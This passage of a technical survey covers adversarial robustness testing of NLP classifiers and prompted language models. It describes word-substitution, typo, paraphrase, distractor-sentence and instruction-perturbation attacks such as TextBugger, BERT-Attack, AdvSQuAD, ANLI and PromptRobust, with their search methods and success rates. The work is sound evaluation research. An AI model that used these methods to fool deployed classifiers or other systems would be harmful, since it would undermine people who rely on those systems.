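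*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five edits on each important word. For "foolish", these are an inserted space ("f oolish"), a deleted letter ("folish"), two swapped letters ("fooilsh"), a look-alike character ("fo0lish") and a word with a similar meaning ("silly"). The attack keeps the edit that most lowers the model's confidence, while DeepWordBug picks one at random. To save time on long documents, TextBugger first scores each sentence separately and starts with the words in the most influential sentence.

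On IMDB reviews, TextBugger succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services, while DeepWordBug succeeded 68.1% and 56.3% of the time, respectively. Those services have changed a great deal since 2018, so the results don't measure how robust the current versions are.

**BERT-Attack** gets its replacements from BERT, which learned during training to predict missing words from their context. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, argue that this gives more fluent results than an embedding, because a word has the same neighbours in an embedding whatever the sentence. They leave the original word visible when generating replacements, which keeps the suggestions closer to it. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog".

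BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. In one review that ended "I highly recommend it", replacing "highly" with "inordinately" changed the model's classification to negative.

**SememePSO** changes both the source of substitute words and the search method. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) takes substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they share the same sememes in at least one sense. This gave about 11 substitutes per word on SST-2, compared with about three from a thesaurus, but the matches are looser. For "pie", the thesaurus had no substitutes, while HowNet offered "cheese", "popcorn", "ham"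 and dozens more. Such a swap may be harmless in a film review, but in NLI, replacing "pie" with "popcorn" can change the correct label.

The attack searches for replacements using particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one random word replaced. In every round, each copy may take words from its own best version so far and from the best version any copy has reached, and some copies also get a random new replacement. The attack stops when a copy fools the model, or after 20 rounds. Unlike TextFooler, it can drop a replacement that turns out to be unhelpful.

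Zang and colleagues tested the dictionary and the search separately. These are the success rates against BERT on SST-2:

| Source of words | Greedy search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 74.8% | 91.2% |

HowNet added about 10 points with either search, and the swarm added about 16 with either dictionary. Few papers allow such a clean comparison.

**HotFlip** chooses its edits with gradients and searches more widely than TextFooler. It uses beam search, which keeps several of the most promising texts (ten in TextAttack's version) and extends all of them, whereas a greedy search continues from only the best one. *A2T*, the attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), combines gradients with a TextFooler-style search. It ranks words by gradient, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn and queries the model each time.

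### The number of queries

Queries cost money on a hosted model and take time on a local one. The table shows the average number of queries per text for attacks on BERT. Yelp reviews in these tests averaged about 157 words and SNLI hypotheses about 8.

| Attack | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 273 | 16 |
| TextFooler | 743 | 60 |
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | 6,137 | 613 |
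| Particle swarm with HowNet | 62,346 | 398 |

The first three rows come from the BERT-Attack paper. The last row comes from Yoo and colleagues, who added another similarity constraint and counted only successful attacks, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

There are no comparable query counts for the two typo attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, because their papers report different measurements. After ranking the words, DeepWordBug needs about one query per edit and TextBugger about five. Li and colleagues timed both attacks on Amazon's service, where TextBugger took 4.6 seconds per IMDB review and DeepWordBug took 44. HotFlip isn't comparable either, because it relies mainly on gradients instead of querying the model for each edit.

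Yoo and colleagues compared the searches by giving each one the same edits and constraints. These are their results for BERT with substitutes from the thesaurus WordNet. MR is a set of short film reviews.

| Search method | MR: success | MR: queries | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
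| Words ranked by gradient | 53.4% | 24 | 53.7% | 94 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries needed by a search that ranks the words, and roughly quadruples the number needed by beam search. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

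Jin and colleagues' attack was far weaker with randomly chosen words, but they allowed the random version to change only as many words as TextFooler had, whereas Yoo and colleagues let it continue until the label changed or the words ran out. Without a cap, the order often makes little difference to whether an attack succeeds, although it still affects how much of the text has to change. One exception is Yelp with HowNet's larger choice of words, where ranking by deletion succeeded 91.9% of the time and random order 72.3%.

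### How an edit changes what the model reads

Software splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list, and a language model receives a list of numbers for each token rather than its letters. An edit that looks trivial to a reader can therefore replace a familiar input with a very different one.

Many classifiers of the 2010s had a dictionary of whole words and replaced anything outside it with the same "unknown" token. Misspelling "terrible" therefore removed the word from the model's input, though a person could still read it easily. Li and colleagues designed TextBugger to exploit this weakness. They also found that changing "no" to "No" could affect a prediction, probably because the two forms had separate dictionary entries.

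BERT and later models split unfamiliar words into fragments, so a misspelled word is no longer lost entirely. For instance, "terrible" might be a single token, while "terirble" becomes "ter", "ir" and "ble". The model has to recover the word from pieces that rarely appeared together in training, and every later token shifts by two positions. Replacing a word with a common synonym usually swaps one familiar token for another, so any resulting error comes from what the model has learned about the new word.

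Editing tokens instead of the original text can also introduce errors into the test itself. Morris and colleagues describe attacks that did this and turned "aren't" into "aren'too". They recommend keeping the original text and editing that. Otherwise, the tester may record a failure caused by a software error rather than by the intended perturbation.

### What happens inside the model

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how such edits affect a model's internal computation. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The models were predicting text, not classifying it, so the study can help explain failures but doesn't measure how often the edits would change a label.

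One measure was the average loss per token, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 3.92 on clean text. Replacing 5% of words with synonyms raised it to 4.21, and replacing 5% of characters with ones from neighbouring keys raised it to 5.91. The two rates aren't equivalent, because if each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one error. A tester who compares typos with synonyms should match the share of words affected.

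Chan and colleagues also compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, on clean and altered text. Typos and random characters changed the activations most, while shuffling some tokens left them fairly similar. Part of this difference comes from tokenisation, because after a typo the tenth token of the altered text may belong to a different word from the tenth token of the original. The researchers cut both texts to the same length, but that doesn't realign the words.

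In another experiment, the researchers restored GPT-2's attention heads one at a time. The model has 144 of these components, which move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran an altered text, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the damage this undid. Heads whose weights favour copying the tokens they attend to tended to undo more of the damage, with a correlation of 0.74 for random token replacements and 0.60 for shuffling. The correlation remained after the researchers accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, but they don't claim that copying is the cause.

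Their most useful result for testers is that the choice of replacement tokens matters, not only the number and position of the edits. They used HotFlip, which chooses replacements using gradients, and then put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 rose to 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with random tokens. HotFlip did more damage on all six models, at both 5% and 30%. However, their HotFlip attack had no constraint on meaning, so many of its texts would be useless for a classification test.

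The ranking of the perturbations also depended on the measure. At a rate of 30%, random tokens and random words changed the text GPT-2 wrote next by almost the same amount, but random tokens raised the loss much more. The size of an internal change may not predict whether the label flips, because even a small change may be enough if the model was already close to undecided.

### Random typos or a search

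Random typos are enough for an average-case score. They need only one query per altered text, they work on a model that returns only a label, and the same altered texts can be used to test every model. The tester should make several random versions of each item, because a single typo may fall on a word that doesn't matter, and should choose a typo rate close to that of real users.

Random edits are a poor way to find a model's weak points. Li and colleagues altered 10% of the words in each review at random and changed the models' labels in only 0.8% to 2.7% of cases. TextBugger succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases on the same models, usually with fewer edits. Random edits mostly miss the words that convey sentiment because most words in a review have little to do with it.

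A search is worth running if the tester needs a worst-case score or wants hard examples to keep. Test builders used such attacks to make AdvGLUE, and others have applied the same edits to the instructions in a prompt. Developers also retrain models on the examples the attacks produce, with mixed success. When Morris and colleagues retrained their recurrent network on TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%.

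TextFooler takes about 743 queries per Yelp review, so running it on 1,000 reviews takes about 743,000 queries, and the tester has to start again for each new model. Testing ten random versions of each review takes 10,000 queries. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* stops each search after 200 queries during training and allows 2,000 when measuring robustness. A success rate is hard to interpret without the query limit, since a longer search may find examples that a shorter one missed.

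TextFooler ranks words by small changes in the model's confidence, so nearly every word looks equally unimportant when a hosted model returns only a label. The tester can instead run the attack on a surrogate model that provides scores and send the resulting texts to the hosted model, but many of them may not fool it. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, it classified 87.9% of them correctly.

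## Changing sentences, and examples written by people

Attacks such as TextFooler only replace words, one at a time. Other programs rearrange the words in a sentence or add a new sentence, and people can do both as well as write examples from scratch. AdvGLUE includes items from several of the resulting datasets.

### Paraphrase with a set syntax

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a grammatical structure that the tester chooses. They used more than 50 million sentence pairs, which two of them had made earlier by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence, and the network learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the desired structure.

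The tester supplies only an outline of the new sentence's structure, such as a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network expands the outline into a full structure, and a second writes the paraphrase. With that outline, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly but mislabelled the paraphrase.

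Iyyer and colleagues used ten outlines to paraphrase each of a set of film-review sentences. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. The paraphrases broke 41.8% of the sentences for their classifier, a recurrent network with 83.1% accuracy on ordinary test sentences. Ten plain back-translations per sentence, which mostly swap words and keep the structure, broke 20.2%.

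Some of these failures occurred because the paraphrase no longer fitted the original label. Crowdworkers who labelled a sample of the paraphrases that had fooled the classifier agreed with the original label only 77.1% of the time. One paraphrase dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a favourable review. Retraining on paraphrases cut the share of broken sentences to 31.4% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the researchers tested the retrained classifier only with the outlines they had used in training.

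### Rewriting in another style

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DECODINGTRUST*, rewrote the 872 development sentences of SST-2 as tweets, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry and Biblical prose. Their paraphrasing model could pick the most probable next word every time, which stays closer to the original meaning, or sample less probable words, which gives a stronger style. They also made two versions with smaller edits, one with misspellings and extra spaces and the other with Shakespearean words such as "doth" for "do".

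Deniz and colleagues later tested newer models on the same rewritings for aiXamine. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores are from 2023.

| Version of SST-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.7 | 94.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Misspellings and spaces | 87.4 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
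| Tweet, sampled | 81.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Poetry, sampled | 69.3 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| Shakespeare, sampled | 64.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Bible, most probable words | 71.0 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Bible, sampled | 63.1 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 84.4 |

GPT-4 was much more robust than GPT-3.5, but progress since then looks small. On the sampled Biblical version, GPT-5 mini got two fewer sentences right than GPT-4 did in 2023. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest average across all the rewritings, reached 86.6%.

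One likely reason is that some of the rewritten sentences no longer express the original opinion, so a model could get the label right only by luck. GPT-5 mini scored about five points higher on the Biblical version that kept to the most probable words, which fits this explanation. Testers using these rewritings should have people label a sample first, because otherwise they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the paraphraser.

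### Adding something irrelevant

Jia and Liang avoided paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. For AdvSQuAD, their reading comprehension test, they left the paragraph alone and added a misleading sentence at the end. They produced it in four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
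2. It picks a fake answer of roughly the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

The attack then tries every remaining sentence on the model and keeps the most damaging one. For the four models studied most closely, this cut the average F1 score from 76% to 31%. Adding one of the sentences at random, without querying the model, still cut it to about 43%, so the models were weak against this kind of sentence in general, not just against a carefully chosen one.

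People also did worse on the altered paragraphs. Their F1 score fell from 92.6% to 89.2% when Jia and Liang used a random version of each question, and to 79.5% when they kept the worst result from up to five versions. Most of the larger drop came from the selection, because people occasionally slip on any question, and more versions give them more chances to slip. Human and model scores are comparable only if the tester selects the examples the same way for both.

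Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if it reacts to a change that doesn't matter, and overstable if it fails to react to one that does. The film-review classifier that changed its answer when "terrible" became "horrific" was oversensitive. The models fooled by AdvSQuAD were overstable, because they treated a sentence about NBC as if it answered a question about ABC.

Training on such examples can help a model do well on AdvSQuAD without improving its reading comprehension. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that the real answer is rarely in the last sentence of an altered paragraph, so a model can learn to ignore that sentence.

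In NLI, adding a sentence could change the relation between premise and hypothesis, so *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) adds statements that are always true. For example, if a premise entails a hypothesis, it still entails it when "and true is true" is added to the hypothesis. Contradiction and neutral labels also stay the same. Annotators agreed with the original labels 91% of the time when the addition was to the hypothesis and 85% when it was to the premise, similar to the agreement on ordinary MNLI items.

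The resulting test, usually called StressTest, was hard for the models of 2018. The most accurate of the six models got 74.2% on ordinary MNLI items. Its accuracy fell to 47.2% when the hypothesis ended in "and true is true", to 39.5% when it ended in "and false is not true", and to 48.2% when the premise ended in "and true is true" repeated five times.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran StressTest on RoBERTa, a newer model. Lengthening the premise lowered its score only slightly, from about 91% on ordinary items to 88%, but ending the hypothesis in "and true is true" lowered it to 68%.

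Naik and colleagues traced the failures to word overlap. The models treated shared words as a sign of entailment, so extra words in the hypothesis pushed them towards "neutral". For one model, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33% to 85% of errors. Wrong "contradiction" answers didn't increase, although the researchers had expected the "not" in "and false is not true" to cause more of them.

They also retrained a simple recurrent network on items ending in "and false is not true". Its accuracy on items with that ending rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it got only 49.0% when they changed the ending to "and green is not red", because it had learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on.

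A random web link is a more realistic distraction. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added random links and user names to tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect the sentiment. RoBERTa changed its prediction on 7.4% of the tweets, and Amazon's commercial service did so on 24.8%. People often put links in tweets but rarely end a sentence with "and true is true", so this failure matters more to a company that sorts customer messages.

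### CheckList's three kinds of test

The random links are part of CheckList, a method and tool that Ribeiro and colleagues based on software testing. The tester lists the skills a task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each skill. The failure rates below are for Google's sentiment service in late 2019.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
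|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes many simple examples with known labels | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should be positive or neutral | 90.4% |
| Invariance | Makes an edit that shouldn't affect the prediction | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet that asks an airline to fly there | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes an edit that should move the prediction a known way, or at least not the opposite way | Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its score more positive | 34.6% |

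A template can produce the simple examples in bulk. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives "I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the service" and every other combination of the words listed for each slot. Google's service failed on 76.4% of these examples.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions from the same model, so they don't need labelled data. This allowed Ribeiro and colleagues to use unlabelled tweets. But a model that classified every tweet as positive would pass every invariance test, so a low failure rate means little unless the model also does well on examples with known answers.

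Minimum functionality tests can also give misleading results. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". It was trained for sentiment analysis on SST-2, which has only positive and negative labels, so the researchers counted its answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Much of the failure rate probably reflects the missing neutral label rather than difficulty understanding the sentences.

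A directional test can also require the label to change. On Quora question pairs, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced a name in only one of two duplicate questions, so they were no longer duplicates. BERT still labeled the pairs as duplicates 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%, although both scored about 91% on the ordinary test.

### Edits that change the right answer

Keeping the same prediction after a decisive change, such as "good" becoming "bad" in a film review, is as wrong as changing the prediction after an irrelevant edit. Label-preserving perturbations cannot reveal the first error, and a model may even look more robust on such a test because its predictions depend little on the input.

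In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also make small edits to its test items, usually ones that change the correct label. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one example, a review says that a film's premise "is promising" but that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. The edited version says that the premise "is perfect" and that the film "creates a deep connection", so the label changes from negative to positive.

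They score a model by its contrast consistency, which is the share of sets where it gets every item right:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x') = y' \text{ for all } (x', y') \in C_i\right]$$

- $N$ is the number of contrast sets, and $C_i$ is one of them, including the original item.
- $x'$ is a text in the set, $y'$ its correct label and $\hat{y}(x')$ the model's answer.
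- $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a sentiment model always gives the edited review the same label as the original. It gets exactly one of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero.

BERT did far better than that. On IMDB reviews, its accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. It was rarely wrong about the original reviews, so it must have given both versions the same label in most of the inconsistent pairs. Members of the research team who hadn't made the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so people found the two sets about equally easy.

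Other tasks had larger drops. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, with a consistency of 59.0%. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model's boundary between labels is wrong but can't confirm that it's right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

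*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied similar edits, called counterfactual revisions, to NLI. People revised either the premise or the hypothesis to fit a different label. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on unrevised pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise.

The gap between the last two figures suggests that the model relied heavily on the hypothesis. If only the premise changes, a model that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answer as before, which is now wrong. A small network trained only on hypotheses got 69% on the ordinary test. After retraining on a mixture of original and revised pairs, in which the same hypothesis could appear with different labels, it got 44%.

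Training on such revisions can also improve a model. With 8,300 training pairs, replacing most of the originals with revised pairs raised accuracy on revised items from 55.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unrevised items from 77.8% to 73.5%.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that often predicts the right label but has no necessary connection with it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test built around the shortcut of assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from words in the premise.

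The shortcut works well on ordinary data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 pairs in MNLI's training set where the hypothesis used only words from the premise. Entailment was the right answer for 2,158 of them, so a model that always answered "entailment" in such cases would be right 89% of the time.

HANS tests for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. A model that uses the shortcut would wrongly label each pair below as an entailment.

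| Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A premise entails anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The researchers used templates to generate 10,000 pairs for each assumption. In half of the pairs, the hypothesis follows from the premise, as "The actor advised the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". They then used the pairs to test four models trained on MNLI, including BERT.

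The models were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but most of their scores on the other pairs were below 10%, where guessing would get 50%. BERT got 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. A model that always answered "entailment" would average close to 50% overall, so a tester should report separate scores for pairs with and without entailment.

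BERT may have been able to tell a subject from an object despite scoring 0%. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, and conclude that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that ability. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the problem.

The same shortcut can explain opposite errors on StressTest. Adding "and true is true" reduces the overlap between the sentences, and models answer "neutral" more often. When Naik and colleagues swapped one word for its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", nearly all the words matched, and an average of 86% of the models' errors were answers of "entailment". The best model got only 36.4% of these pairs right.

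### ANLI: people writing against a model

HANS requires the tester to know which shortcut to look for. Nie and colleagues instead paid crowdworkers to find weaknesses, and published the results as Adversarial NLI (ANLI).

Each worker received a passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label while trying to make a model choose a different one. The worker saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model chose the wrong label, two other people checked the example's label, and a third broke ties. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

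In one item, a news story describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model answered "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had the workers try to fool it. In the table, the error rate is the share of all written hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check.

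| Round | Model the workers wrote against | Passages | Training / development / test items | Confirmed error rate | Best test accuracy in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.3% | 73.8% (RoBERTa) |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.1% | 50.7% (XLNet) |
| 3 | Copies of RoBERTa with more training data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 8.6% | 48.3% (XLNet) |

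Models trained on examples from all three rounds have the best scores. Guessing would get 33%. The development and test sets contain only examples that fooled the model, so accuracy on them isn't an estimate of accuracy on whatever people write. An expert who reviewed 500 development items from each round considered 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable, too few to explain the low scores.

The most recent ANLI scores in this literature come from Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. Their best version of BERT-Large, trained on human examples from round 1 and machine-made imitations of them, scored 50.1%, 43.4% and 40.2% on the three rounds. They chose a small 2018 model to study the training data. This literature has no ANLI scores for 2026 models.

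Nie and colleagues hoped that new rounds would keep the test from becoming too easy. Dynabench, a platform introduced in 2021, made this approach available for other tasks, including hate speech detection.

### Are the examples skewed towards one model's weaknesses?

Gardner and colleagues chose not to show their editors any model's answers during editing. They argue that collecting examples against a model biases the data towards that model's failures, making it less representative of the task as a whole.

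ANLI's own results support them. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary data, RoBERTa was clearly better on MNLI, at about 91% compared with 87%. On ANLI, the ranking depended on which model the workers had been trying to fool:

| Test set | Target | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

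BERT scored zero in round 1 because that round kept only examples it got wrong. But BERT scored higher than RoBERTa in the rounds that targeted RoBERTa, although BERT is the weaker model on ordinary data.

The content of the examples also changed with the target model. About 38% of the round 1 items depended on numbers or dates, but less than half that share did in round 3, after the models had trained on earlier examples. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), a later analysis of the collection, describes this shift as expected, because writers explore many kinds of reasoning and then settle on those that are hardest for the current model.

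Nie and colleagues reply that in rounds 2 and 3 they sent each attempt to a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa, so that a worker couldn't exploit the quirks of one copy. These groups of copies still scored only about 20% on the examples collected against them, well below chance. The researchers take this as evidence of weaknesses shared by the whole class of model.

That answers only part of the objection, because the copies had the same architecture and training data. BERT's scores are better evidence against it. BERT scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3 even though nobody had written those examples to fool it, so much of the difficulty must carry over between models. ANLI is therefore a reasonable source of hard examples, but a poor way to rank a target model against other models. The researchers suggest targeting a wider mix of architectures in future rounds.

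Sinha and colleagues found that training on synthetic attacks with small edits, such as word substitutions, didn't make a model more robust to examples written by people, and could make it less robust. They note that people make much larger changes and learn from each other's successes. Their method imitates this by recombining pieces of examples written by people. For instance, it combined a sentence about the population of Nassau County with one about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

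Adding such imitations to the human examples from round 1 raised BERT-Large's accuracy from 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2 and from 29.4% to 40.2% on round 3. The model started at or below chance and was still wrong more often than right, but these gains were on examples that people wrote later and against a different model. A developer who retrains a classifier on TextFooler's output and sees better scores under TextFooler can't assume a similar gain on examples written by people.

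## Changing the instruction or the format

The perturbations described so far change the text the model classifies. With a prompted model, a tester can leave that text alone and change the instruction ("Classify this review as positive or negative"), the solved examples or the layout.

A typo in a review can cause one wrong label. A typo in the instruction can affect every review in the test, because the same instruction goes in front of all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore define an attack on the instruction by its effect on a whole dataset:

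$$\max_{P' \in \mathcal{C}(P)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}[f_\theta(P', x_i);\, y_i]$$

- $P$ is the original instruction, $\mathcal{C}(P)$ is the set of edited versions that the tester allows, and $P'$ is one of them.
- $x_i$ is one of the $N$ unedited texts in the dataset, and $y_i$ is its correct label.
- The other symbols mean the same as in the definition for a single text.

As with a universal trigger, an edit is judged by the total damage it does across all items, so a successful edit may leave many individual labels unchanged. The search takes a lot of computation because the tester has to run the model on many items to judge a single edit. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a dataset for each altered instruction. They used at most 1,000 items per dataset, and only 200 with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

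### PromptRobust

PromptRobust (2023) tested models that are now well out of date. It covers 13 datasets, eight from GLUE and the rest for tasks such as translation and maths. Some instructions stated the task directly, while others gave the model a role ("In the role of a sentiment analysis tool..."). Both types came with and without three solved examples, which made four kinds of instruction. The researchers kept the three best instructions of each kind and ran seven attacks on them, which gave 84 altered instructions for each model and dataset. After they left out two models on four datasets, the total was 4,788. Some of the same researchers later released PromptBench, a software library for evaluating language models.

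The table shows how each attack changed an instruction to "calculate the answer to the following problem". The last column gives the performance drop rate (PDR), the fall in performance divided by performance with the clean instruction. A PDR of 0.33 means the model lost a third of its original score.

| Level | Attack | Change to the instruction | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "answer" becomes "answers" | 0.21 |
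| Character | DeepWordBug | "answer" becomes "answex" | 0.17 |
| Word | TextFooler | "answer" becomes "address" | 0.31 |
| Word | BERT-Attack | "answer" becomes "sum" | 0.33 |
| Sentence | CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 0.12 |
| Sentence | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 0.11 |
| Meaning | Translation from another language | "Compute the result of" | 0.22 |

The paper's introduction gives a drop of 39% for word-level attacks, which doesn't match the 31% and 33% in its detailed results.

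Asking for the "address" of a maths problem is arguably a different request, so some of these drops may not reflect a weakness in the model. Five people compared a sample of 100 altered instructions with the originals and accepted at least 85% of them. One rejected instruction told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" where the original said "choose". When Zhu and colleagues left out the kinds of change that people rejected, the word-level drops were only slightly smaller, at 0.29 and 0.31.

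The drops varied far more between models than between attacks:

| Model | Average PDR, all datasets | PDR on SST-2 | Clean accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 96.1% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.04 | 94.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 92.9% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0.51 | 0.24 | 90.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 21.1% |

Vicuna's PDR of 0.69 is hard to interpret because its accuracy was already very low with clean instructions. It got 21% on SST-2, where guessing would get 50%, so it was probably often failing to give either label.

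GPT-4's PDR of 0.08 has a different problem, which is that the researchers didn't attack GPT-4 directly. Doing so would have cost too much, so they gave it the instructions they had made against ChatGPT. Such instructions often transfer poorly. BERT-Attack had a PDR of 0.21 when it targeted Flan-T5-large directly, but only 0.05 when Flan-T5-large received instructions made against ChatGPT. A direct attack on GPT-4 might have lowered its accuracy much more, since even the instructions made against ChatGPT reduced its accuracy on SST-2 by about a quarter.

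Solved examples helped. The average PDR was 0.33 to 0.34 for instructions without them and 0.21 for instructions with them.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 15 perturbations, none of which involves a search. The figures here come from the October 2026 revision and differ from those in the first version.

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
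| Word-level | typos, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | new vocabulary, new syntax, or free rewording, all by GPT-4o |

The main results come from six sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. These are classification tasks only in a broad sense. The model picks one letter from a short list, but "B" means something different in each question, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacks knowledge of the subject. A tester therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a typo would make a model misclassify a film review. Most of the perturbations also change the question rather than an instruction shared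 by all the items.

The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging perturbation in each group. The models saw no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
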